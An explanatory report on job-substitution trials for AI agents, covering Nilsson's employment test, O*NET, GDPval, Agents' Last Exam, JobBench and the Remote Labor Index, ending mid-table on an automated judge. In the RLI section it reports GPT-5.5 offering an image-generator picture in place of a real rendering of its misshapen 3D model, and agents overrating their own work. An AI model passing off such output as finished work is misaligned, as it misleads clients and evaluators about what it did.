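# Job-substitution trials as a method for evaluating autonomous AI systems

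## What a job-substitution trial is and how a job differs from a task

A job-substitution trial tests whether an AI system can do a worker's job, or a real part of it, to the standard the worker has to meet. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a very small trial in which a writer at Epoch AI asked AI systems to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model, write a newsletter article from supplied data, and move a finished article from Google Docs onto two publishing platforms. The writer counted a task as done only if the product was good enough to use, and by that standard the systems of early 2026 failed all three.

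Most AI evaluation relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that a computer can score quickly and often. Epoch AI points out that quick scoring favours clean, closed-ended problems, and paid work is seldom like that. By February 2026, models had matched human experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic work from many occupations, but the economic effects of AI remained muted. Slow adoption could explain part of that gap, so the gap alone does not prove that the benchmark is flawed. It is still a reason to accept slower and less tidy measurement in exchange for evidence on whether a system could take a worker's place, which is what an employer would want to know.

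An agent is an AI model that has tools and a goal and takes many steps without anyone dictating each one. The scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent (tools, memory, prompts, sometimes a second model that criticises the first). A trial always measures the model and scaffold together, along with the skill of whoever set them up. Epoch AI's writer, for example, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task with off-the-shelf products, and thought that heavier users might get better results.

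The human comparator is the person or group whose results on the same work the agent is measured against. The acceptance standard is the quality at which a client or employer would accept the work without redoing it, and it can be much stricter than a grade. The newsletter article in Epoch AI's trial was readable, and a marker giving partial credit might well have scored it respectably, but it had so many small errors that the writer preferred to start over.

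Reliability matters in the same way. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. According to an earlier essay from Epoch AI, the best model of early 2025 could complete tasks of about an hour with a 50% success rate, and tasks of about 15 minutes with an 80% success rate. Many real jobs require a success rate of 95% or more.

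Substitution means doing the work in a person's place, and augmentation means helping a person do it. Much research on automation blurs the two. Epoch AI's *Challenges in Predicting AI Automation* separates full automation of a task from partial automation, which makes the worker more productive, and from deskilling, which lowers the skill the task requires. In a trial, the distinction between substitution and augmentation usually depends on how much help the agent got. The agent that wrote the newsletter article received about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. Human writers get comments from colleagues too, so a fair test should allow some feedback, but not so much that the person commenting is doing the job.

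### Nilsson's employment test

The idea of measuring AI by the jobs it can do predates autonomous AI agents. In a 2005 *AI Magazine* article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". In the Turing test, a program tries to pass for a human in conversation. To pass the employment test, AI programs would have to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. Progress would be the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. In a later history of the field, Nilsson (2010) explained that he meant every kind of paid job, from unskilled labour to management, and that the criterion was building machines that can do "what we now pay humans to do".

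Nilsson took the jobs from America's Job Bank, an existing list of more than 1,500 entries. His lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), show a sample of 22, including receptionist, paralegal, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Many of the listed jobs require a body, which a software agent lacks.

Nilsson described the new test as "perhaps more stringent" than Turing's, in a passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. Its result is a fraction that can rise gradually, whereas a program either passes or fails the Turing test. Dissatisfaction with the Turing test was common at the time. In the same anniversary issue, Cohen's *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (2005) lists the usual complaints that the test is too behavioural, too oriented to language and not grounded in the physical world. Nilsson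 expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of them.

Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, objected to the goal of human-level AI itself. They argued that AI has no more need to copy people than aeroplanes have to copy birds, and that human cognition is not in short supply. Nilsson answered partly on economic grounds, arguing that as long as people cost more than machines, there will be strong pressure to build machines that do what people now do for pay. That argument still supports using jobs as a yardstick, even for those who reject "human-level" as a scientific target.

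Nilsson also softened the test in the same article. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the AI research institute MIRI, quotes him saying that we can test whether the capability to automate a job exists, without waiting for anyone to automate it. One of his reasons was that many present jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. This version of the test doesn't limit what the capability may cost. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, distinguishes AI that can reproduce a human at any cost and speed from AI that is as cheap as the human and usable in the same situations. An agent could pass a trial in the first sense and still be too expensive or too slow to be worth hiring.

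To test AI systems, MIRI suggested a vocational exam for each job, modelled on the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) later tried something similar. Its *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* reports two pilot studies that used 13 tasks from certification and licensing tests in six occupations. Experts judged what AI could do, but no system sat the tests. The experts found some task descriptions ambiguous and struggled to compare AI with human skills.

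In a chapter for the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis raises a deeper problem with exams, which is that they were designed to tell one human from another or to judge whether a human is fit for something. An examiner who passes a lorry driver can assume that the driver can also read a delivery note and will phone the depot when the road is shut, but nobody can assume this of a machine.

### What a role contains that a task list leaves out

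Evaluators use "task" to mean a piece of work with a stated starting point and a stated product. A role is the continuing set of duties, context and responsibilities that one worker holds. In 1996, Nilsson described something like a role when he challenged researchers to build an errand-running robot for an ordinary office building. The robot would have to work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming, and learn tasks that Nilsson expected its programmers not to have foreseen. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) took up the goal of the 2005 article and listed conditions for testing general AI that are much like those of employment. The surroundings are open and keep changing, other agents affect the outcome, and the system exists continually over a long period.

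First, a task list leaves out the work of finding out what needs doing. Epoch AI's writer had already done that part of the job by deciding what was worth an article before giving the agent a topic, the survey questions and all the results.

Jobs also depend on context that nobody has written down. Models can write a reasonable email faster than any person, yet people still write their own. To see why, Epoch AI examined emails that one of its staff had received. Replying to a message about a job opportunity requires knowing whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. Following up on a project requires knowing what was said in a conversation the AI was not part of. Access to a calendar would show when the recipient is free, but giving the AI the contents of conversations might mean routinely recording them, which would raise problems with privacy and social norms.

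Colleagues and customers make demands that no single task captures, such as helping someone else finish their work. They also interrupt: a receptionist halfway through booking a room may have to answer the phone and deal with a courier before returning to the booking. A typical benchmark problem doesn't change while the agent works on it. METR's researchers knew about this difference and scored their own tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors, including a changing environment and the lack of purely automatic scoring. A job also requires memory, so a worker in the sixth week should recall what a customer was promised in the second.

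Finally, a job includes responsibility for mistakes. While one agent was transferring the article, its cursor stopped over the publish button, and the writer feared it was about to send a post with garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers. The agent didn't publish the post, but if it had, the writer would have had to send the correction and the apology.

Splitting a job into tasks creates difficulties of its own. Each task depends on context held in the others, and when the whole job goes wrong it is hard to tell which task was at fault. Even if each task succeeds most of the time, errors accumulate along the chain. These difficulties weaken the argument that a role is only a long list of tasks, with finding out what needs doing and remembering a promise among them. Epoch AI considers an extreme form of this argument, in which a machine that could do every one-second task could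 run the whole economy, because any large job splits into small ones.

The list of tasks in a job also changes once a machine starts doing some of them. In Epoch AI's example of preparing for a podcast, if a model wrote better questions than the staff, the hard part of the job would become following up well during the recording, a skill that a list written beforehand might not include. For this reason, the writer did not treat success on all three tasks as the end of the job.

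### O*NET, the catalogue behind many studies

Researchers nevertheless tend to begin with tasks, because there is a large public catalogue of them. The Occupational Information Network, or O*NET, is a free database that the US Department of Labor sponsors and updates every quarter. It covers 923 occupations, which together include more than 55,000 jobs, and describes the knowledge, skills and activities each occupation requires and the tasks its workers perform. Its more than 19,000 task statements are grouped under more than 2,000 detailed work activities, which are grouped under 325 intermediate activities and then 41 general ones that recur across the economy.

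In *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) reviewed 19 core studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used O*NET. Researchers in this field typically rate how far AI could do or assist each task, or match records of real chatbot use to the task statements, and then add up the results by occupation. Most such research does not count as a trial, because the researchers do not give an agent the work and inspect what it produces. Researchers who do run trials use O*NET mainly as a sampling frame, to choose occupations and duties that represent more than the office work they already know.

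A task list has known gaps as a description of a job. Workers report how often they do each task, but not how long it takes. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used frequency answers for 12,495 tasks to study whether jobs are spread across many tasks or concentrated in a few. To read the resulting shares as shares of working time, they had to assume that all tasks within an occupation take equally long. An agent that can do half the tasks on an occupation's list may therefore cover much more or much less than half of the working week.

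HumRRO, the research organisation where Putka and Voss work, also points out that most of the 19 studies in the review concentrated on tasks, with less attention to collaboration, helping others and adapting to change. Psychologists who study job performance count all three as parts of it. The catalogue's managers are widening its description of working conditions. A technical report of September 2026, announced in O*NET's *What's New?*, raises the number of measurable elements from 57 to 81 for a future release, with additions such as digital collaboration and workload. The new elements will describe a job's setting more fully but will not include details such as the customer's history or the colleague's half-finished request.

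### Designs in order of realism

Trials differ in how much of the job they include. The seven designs in use range roughly from least to most realistic.

1. Separate tasks: researchers lift single pieces of work out of an occupation, attach the instructions and files, and run many systems on the same set. This brings real occupational content into a test with the best control, repeatability and sample size of the seven, at the price of leaving out nearly everything that makes a role.
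2. Complete projects: the agent receives a commission of the kind a client pays a freelancer for, and must deliver all of it. The client's standard of acceptance comes in, but projects are expensive to collect and judge, so samples shrink and the graders' opinions weigh more.
3. Simulated workplaces: a software imitation of a business surrounds the agent with scripted or AI-played colleagues and customers. Interruptions and memory start to count and researchers can still rerun the test, though long runs limit their number and the colleagues are only as lifelike as their designers made them.
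4. An organisation's own work: staff give agents duties from their own week, as at Epoch AI. Unwritten context enters, and so does a judge who would have to live with the product, but the tasks are few, the judge usually knows which work is the machine's, and outsiders can seldom repeat the exercise.
5. Live placements: the agent holds a real role with real money or customers, as in Project Vend, where Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop. Mistakes now have consequences, but there is often only one agent in one place, and nobody can run the same month twice.
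6. Controlled comparisons: an employer assigns cases from the same job to AI or to human workers, ideally at random. This keeps the real customers and recovers much of the lost control, with large samples where the work comes in high volume, which favours standardised jobs.
7. Company replacements: a business gives the work to AI for good and reports how it went. Nothing about the setting is artificial, but there is rarely a comparison group, no one can repeat the event, and the company decides what to disclose.

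The order is approximate, since a controlled comparison of a narrow job may keep less of the role than a good simulation. Scores from different designs are also hard to compare. When an agent does well on separate tasks but badly in a placement, the cause may be missing instructions, a stricter judge, or different work.

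## Task benchmarks built from real occupations

The best-known benchmark built from the tasks of real occupations is OpenAI's GDPval, named after gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an early indicator of AI's economic effects. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so adoption figures show a technology's effects late. Testing directly what models can do might show those effects sooner.

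### How GDPval works

GDPval covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. GPT-4o labeled every O*NET task in an occupation as digital or not, and the occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. People in the chosen occupations, which range from compliance officer to film editor and concierge, together earn about $3 trillion a year. Up to 40% of an occupation's weighted tasks could be non-digital, and GDPval does not include those tasks.

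OpenAI then recruited professionals with at least four years' experience in their occupation (the average was 14) to write tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished document, spreadsheet, video or design. The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, includes a request for a one-page stage plot for a touring band. The request lists every musician's equipment and places the drummer's loudspeaker at about ten o'clock. Human reviewers checked each task five times on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published scores come from a subset of 220, five per occupation. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

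Another professional from the same occupation grades the results by reading the request and the files, then ranking two or more deliverables without knowing who or what made them. Each comparison takes more than an hour. For the main results, OpenAI ran each model three times on each task and had three people grade each output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because graders could sometimes guess the model from its style, and Grok's outputs occasionally included its name.

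A win means the grader preferred the model's deliverable to the professional's, and a tie means the grader thought them equally good. The headline score is the percentage of comparisons that end in a win or a tie. At a score of 50%, often treated as parity, graders still prefer the professional's version in half of all comparisons.

Winning or tying against a human deliverable does not show that a model's work meets the acceptance standard, because the human's work may be too weak for any client to accept. A model can also lose with work that a client would have accepted, and this seems to be common. When OpenAI asked other experts to review GPT-5's losses, their most frequent verdict was that the model's work was acceptable but the human's was stronger. They rated about 29% of the losses "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% rated "catastrophic". In 23% of cases, they disagreed with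 the first grader and preferred the model's version. Graders of the same work agreed with each other 71% of the time, so any single verdict depends a good deal on personal judgment.

### The scores in 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with wins or ties in 47.6% of comparisons. Graders liked its layout and slides, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Models lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions. Some faults were easy to fix. A longer prompt telling GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them, along with other scaffold changes, raised its win rate by about five percentage points.

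Scores rose quickly after that. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) reports scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On those figures, graders preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.5's in only about 15% of comparisons.

OpenAI's later launch tables dropped the human comparison. *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in July, gives ratings from Artificial Analysis instead, and the results in *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, include no GDPval entry. Artificial Analysis runs the GDPval tasks with its own scaffold, compares the models' deliverables with one another and converts the outcomes into Elo ratings, as used in chess. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins were about 25 points either way, so the three were tied. Patwardhan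 and colleagues had anticipated that stronger models could become the baseline once models surpassed the human one. The ratings still distinguish between models, but without a human baseline they don't show how any model compares with a professional.

### When delegation with review pays

The GDPval paper also asks when it makes economic sense to give a model the work first. Suppose a professional would charge H for a task. The model's attempt costs M, a professional's review of it costs R, and the reviewer accepts the result with probability w. If the reviewer rejects it, the professional does the task from scratch. The expected cost is M + R + (1 − w)H, and delegation pays when this is less than H. The condition simplifies to:

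M + R < wH, or w > (M + R)/H

With M = $5, R = $60 and H = $400, w has to exceed 65/400, or about 16%, so a model that fails five times out of six is still worth trying.

OpenAI's averages were less favourable to the model: a review cost $86 and the professional's work cost $361. GPT-5's attempts cost under a dollar, so the threshold win rate was about 24%. Using GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, cost more than leaving the work to the professional. Using GPT-5, at 39.0%, cut the cost by about 15%. If the reviewer keeps requesting new attempts until one is good enough, and each attempt has the same chance of success, the expected cost approaches (M + R)/w. The threshold stays the same, but GPT-5's saving grows to almost 40%.

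These calculations understate the saving in two ways. They count only wins as acceptable work, although experts also called a lot of the losing work acceptable. They also leave out the cost of checking the professional's own work, though many employers would check it anyway.

Even so, the calculation describes augmentation. At the 16% threshold, a professional reviews all of a hundred tasks and then does 84 of them. The employer still needs someone with the full skill, because the reviewer must be able to tell good work from bad and do the job when the model fails. With a much better model (w = 85%) and the same costs, each task needs $120 of professional time instead of $400, so a firm with a fixed amount of work could manage with fewer people. That would reduce employment, but it would not show that the agent can fill the role of any remaining professional.

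Substitution removes the reviewer, so bad deliverables go out unchecked. If L is the average loss from each one, delegation now costs M + (1 − w)L. At w = 90% and with the other figures unchanged, delegation saves money only if L is below $3,950, and one wrong figure in a contract can cost far more than that. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out catastrophic mistakes. Other benchmarks offer little help in estimating them. *ShellBench* (2026) compares seven sets of professional tasks, including GDPval, and only one has a safety component.

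### Other tasks, other answers

According to *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, the scope of a benchmark like GDPval depends on how its makers construct the tasks and which kinds of work they include. Three benchmarks from 2026 differ in these choices.

APEX-Agents is a benchmark from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes it as a set of 480 tasks, 160 each in investment banking, law and management consulting. The agent gets a request and a workspace full of files, and has to produce work such as a financial analysis or a legal memo. It passes only if the work satisfies a private list of criteria. Mercor also reports how many tasks an agent passes in all of eight attempts. This is a severe test of reliability, because an agent with an 80% chance of passing each attempt would pass all eight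 only about 17% of the time.

The University of California, Berkeley led the second benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. Yiyou Sun, one of its main authors, told FrontierNews.ai that the team wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass humans in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027, according to the business news site PYMNTS (*AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*). *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, based on projects that professionals had already completed, often over days or weeks. The agent works on a virtual computer with the software a professional would use, and in most cases a script compares its output with a hidden reference. Many tasks have a preliminary check, such as whether a cutting tool avoids collisions, and an agent that fails it scores zero on the task.

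OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, did best, fully completing 24.0% of the public tasks, though PYMNTS reports 26.2%. Most failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and agents often wrote an improvised script where a professional would have used specialised software.

By November 2026, the best result had risen to 45.9%, achieved by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Some of that rise comes from a revision of the tasks. With the same scaffold and effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 38.2% of the earlier tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, and 43.4% of the revised ones. Companies may also quote scores that include partial credit. OpenAI lists 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which matches the model's average with partial credit on the earlier leaderboard, where it fully completed 34.2% of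 the tasks.

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over each duty in their occupation. Its 130 tasks span 35 occupations and cover only duties that scored above 3 out of 5. Each task has about 36 yes-or-no criteria, grouped into chains. An agent earns credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it, so a correct conclusion from a faulty calculation earns nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 45.9%.

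Li and colleagues present the benchmark as a measure of enhancement rather than replacement, because workers chose duties they wanted to be rid of. But the agents worked alone and could not ask questions, so the scores are also evidence about substitution in those duties.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both have scores on GDPval, JobBench and Agents' Last Exam:

| Benchmark | What the score counts | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
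|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Comparisons in which graders rated the model's work at least as good as the professional's | 84.9% | 80.3% |
| JobBench (harder half) | Weighted share of criteria chains met in full | 42.7% | 45.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks completed in full | 24.0% | 13.2% |

Part of the spread comes from the scoring. A model can beat one professional's deliverable without passing every item on a checklist, and a second professional might miss some items as well. The choice of tasks also matters, even with the same scoring. On Agents' Last Exam, Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 38.1% of the tasks in the easiest group and none in the hardest. Since the Berkeley team sorted these groups partly by how well current agents did, the overall figure depends on how many tasks come from each group. In GDPval, models also did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer.

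Li and colleagues show the effect of task choice within a single occupation. GDPval's example task for reporters is to produce an edited article from a packet of sources. Reporters in the survey most wanted help with checking facts against source material, so in the JobBench task the agent compares water-quality data and official guidance across several years, finds where readings exceeded the limits and identifies the communities at risk. An agent could do the GDPval task well and still be of little use for the JobBench one. JobBench is itself biased against work that no agent could yet do, because it includes only tasks on which agents, over many attempts, had together met more than 90% of the requirements.

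### Clean tasks

Anson Ho, who tested agents on his own job at Epoch AI, considers why AI matches experts on GDPval but has had muted economic effects. He attributes the gap to the demand for automatic scoring, which restricts developers to clean tasks with a definite end. He compares this to searching under the streetlight, since researchers measure progress where it is easy to see, and success there may not carry over to the rest of a job.

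GDPval does not fit the description of automatic testing very well, since its main results rest on thousands of hours of human grading and its graders weigh matters of taste such as style and layout. Its tasks are clean mainly because the requests include all the context. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. They also tested the effect of missing context by cutting the requests to 42% of their length on average, removing hints such as where to find a figure or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed. This is better evidence for Ho's view than the muted economic effects, because the amount of context was the main thing that changed in the test. Slow adoption could explain the economic effects, especially as Ho wrote only about four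 months after the GDPval paper.

Sun and colleagues also blame benchmarks for the gap between test scores and economic effects, but they responded by building a longer and more realistic one. They still needed results that a computer could check. Their guidelines exclude a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, because there is no objective way to tell whether the result is right, but allow a request to reproduce an existing game, because a script can compare the copy with the original. The work can be long and the software awkward, but somebody has already decided what the result should be, a decision that is part of the work in many jobs.

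### The case for task benchmarks

Task benchmarks still have advantages over more realistic trials, including lower cost. Running Codex with GPT-5.5 on all the public tasks of Agents' Last Exam cost about $570, and automatic grading of a full JobBench run costs about $2. GDPval is the exception because it requires close to 2,000 hours of expert grading for each model. OpenAI's automated grader is far cheaper and agrees with human graders 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which human graders agree with each other, but OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute.

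Task benchmarks are also repeatable. Because the tasks stay the same, researchers can change the model or the scaffold and measure the effect. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice among well-built scaffolds, which they could not have learned from a single agent in a single shop. However, fixed tasks can leak into training data, and GDPval's 220 requests are public. The Berkeley team published only about a tenth of its tasks and plans to rotate the rest in over time.

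Covering many occupations matters because results from one may not hold in another, and a trial in one workplace cannot reveal such differences. In 2025 the strongest models came close to matching professionals on GDPval's tasks from government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model did poorly.

Finally, blind grading protects against the judge's expectations. Ho knew that Claude had written the newsletter article, and a judge who knows this may look harder for mistakes or forgive more of them. GDPval's graders did not see who had produced each piece, and even when they could guess from the style, they could compare it with a professional's version of the same work.

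## Studies of complete freelance and remote-work projects

Freelance projects differ from most benchmark tasks because a real client decided whether to pay for the result. Researchers can take work that clients have already bought and give an agent the same brief and files. An early benchmark of this kind, SWE-Lancer, used freelance software projects. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the first to ground the testing of complete coding jobs in real payments. The question in SWE-Lancer's title is whether language models could earn $1 million from such work. Later studies covered more of the range of freelance work, which also includes animating videos, drawing floor plans and designing logos.

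### How the Remote Labor Index works

The broadest of these studies is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Remote Labor Index* that the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, with a combined price of about $144,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large, at up to 450 hours and $22,500.

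The researchers began their search for projects with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelancers. They preferred these to O*NET's occupations because O*NET describes the continuing responsibilities of long-term workers, while freelance projects are self-contained. They dropped about a third of the categories, advertised in the rest, and bought samples of past work for an average of $41 each. The 358 freelancers they recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform and supplied 550 projects, of which 207 passed review. The study's other projects came from rarer kinds of digital work, and included some that the team found online and used with the owners' permission.

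Some of the exclusions probably make the benchmark easier for agents. The RLI excludes projects that require dealing with the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. It also leaves out open-ended contracts and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

Other exclusions probably make the RLI harder. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. They also left out back-end, desktop and mobile software because judges had to be able to view everything in a web browser. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) attribute the RLI's lean towards multimedia work to this requirement. The benchmark's largest fields include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture.

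Mazeika and colleagues argue that this mix is closer to the freelance market than that of earlier benchmarks, which concentrate on software, research and writing. But their comparison counts Upwork's categories rather than its jobs, so a category with few jobs weighs as much as one with thousands, and they acknowledge that the jobs lean more towards software. An RLI score is best read as a measure of performance on design and audiovisual projects, with some data and office work, rather than as the share of all remote work that agents can do.

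An evaluator reads the brief, then examines the freelancer's deliverable, followed by the agent's. The agent passes if its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did and a reasonable client would accept it. If the freelancer's version has a small flaw, the evaluator must forgive a similar flaw in the agent's. Three evaluators vote, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority passes the agent's work. The team first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

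These judgments were quicker and less blind than GDPval's. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison, partly because they were told to stop when they found a fatal flaw. They also knew which deliverable was the agent's and were trained to recognize typical AI failures, such as nonsensical text in images. That training helps them catch real defects, but it may also make them look harder for defects in the agent's work than a client would.

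Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The follow-up checks are better evidence. The team re-examined every deliverable that evaluators had passed, and two of the researchers judged 50 random comparisons again without finding a wrongly rejected one. But 50 checks can only rule out an error rate above about 5.8%. The best agent passed 2.5% of projects, so if even 5% of rejections were wrong, evaluators would have missed about two thirds of its successes.

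### One project from brief to verdict

One of the RLI's ten public projects is the interior design of an apartment. According to Brand and Burnham, it was the most expensive of the ten, and the professional reported spending 22 hours on it. The client supplies a scanned floor plan from the property register, a close-up plan of the bathroom, photographs and extra measurements. The brief requires three bathroom designs, with a wall-hung toilet in a marked position, and six furniture layouts for the apartment.

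Each bathroom design needs a materials board, the 3D model and at least three rendered views, including one from above. Each furniture layout needs a floor plan with dimensions in feet and inches, although the original plan is metric. The designer then picks one layout and draws its lighting, electrical, flooring and toilet-installation plans. The client also wants a clean digital tracing of the original plan.

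An agent gets this brief, the files and a list of formats the evaluators can open. In the 2025 runs, the prompt also included the instruction "Do not ask any questions." Much of the difficulty is keeping the pieces consistent. The rendered views have to show the room in the 3D model, and the model has to match the plan, or a builder could not use them together.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update, compares three newer agents on what is evidently the same project. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. An evaluator who looked only at the picture could have passed the work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced the best floor plan and 3D model of the three, but the verdict was still that a client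 would not accept the work as finished.

Failures in the original 2025 runs were often much cruder. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons for about 400 judgments into four overlapping categories. Poor quality affected 45.6% of deliverables, and 35.7% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. Another 17.6% had corrupt, empty or unusable files. In 14.8%, parts of the work were inconsistent, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next. The few successes were mainly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts. For example, one agent passed with two Halloween-themed Facebook advertisements.

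### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Manus, a commercial general-purpose agent, did best of the six agents tested at launch, with an automation rate of 2.5%. It completed $1,720 of the $144,000 of work, so it cannot have passed any of the largest projects. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reported a top score of 4%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Three much higher scores followed in July.

The ranking on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page gives no confidence intervals for the automation rate. Its percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, which makes the sampling error easy to work out:

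| Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 | 2.3% to 7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 | 3.8% to 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 11.8% to 21.0% |

The rise from 2.5% to 4.17% is four projects out of 240 and could easily be chance. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is 18 projects out of the same 240, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The intervals account only for chance in which projects were included, not for evaluators' mistakes or the kinds of work the RLI leaves out. The ranking dates from late July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and the other models of that autumn, so it probably understates what agents could do by the end of the year.

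Early reports in the newsletter Import AI (2026) and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had results for only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government had restricted access to the model before the run finished. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 passes, so Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all 22 missing projects.

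According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and difficulty levels, so there was little reason to expect the score to change much. The final score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 passes out of 240, which implies that Fable 5 passed three of the last 22.

### How much of the rise came from the models

The agents' tools, working environment and budgets changed between October 2025 and July 2026, as did the models. Human evaluators still did the checking.

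Brand and Burnham suspect the original set-up held the agents back. The computer-use agents had an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. Their virtual machines ran Linux, which does not support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360. Command-line agents had to generate video with a separate model, which often garbled text. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety later added software and extended the time limit, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 3.75%, so more time and better tools alone did not help much.

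For the July runs, the Center for AI Safety put each model in its developer's own coding agent (Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex). It added a tool that let the agent operate graphical programs by taking a screenshot, clicking or typing, and taking another screenshot to see the result. The agent worked on a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional applications, had up to 24 hours for each project, and could use a powerful graphics processor.

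The evaluators also introduced a worker-critic loop. A second agent opens the deliverable, compares it with the brief as a demanding client would, and sends it back for revision until it is satisfied or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. Spending in the 2025 runs fits that explanation. An average attempt cost $2.34, although Scale Labs allowed up to $30, so the budget rarely stopped an agent from improving its work.

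The new spending limit was $50 for each project, or $150 for Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety set the higher limit because Fable 5 costs more per token (the unit of text by which developers charge) and would otherwise have reached the limit on too many projects. No older model has a published score in the new set-up, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is due to better models. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had the same tools, critic and time as Fable 5 and scored about half as much or less, which suggests that a good part of Fable 5's result is due to the model, though the larger budget may also have helped.

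These budgets are large enough to matter to a client. Under GDPval's delegation rule, trying Fable 5 first on an average RLI project saves money only if the attempt and the review together cost less than 15.8% of $633, or about $100. An attempt that used the full $150 would lose money on average even if the review were free. Many attempts presumably cost less than $150, and a client could do better by giving the agent only the kinds of project it is good at.

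### Why an automated judge failed

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The researchers adjusted its strictness until its average pass rate on four earlier agents matched the human figure of 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
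|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
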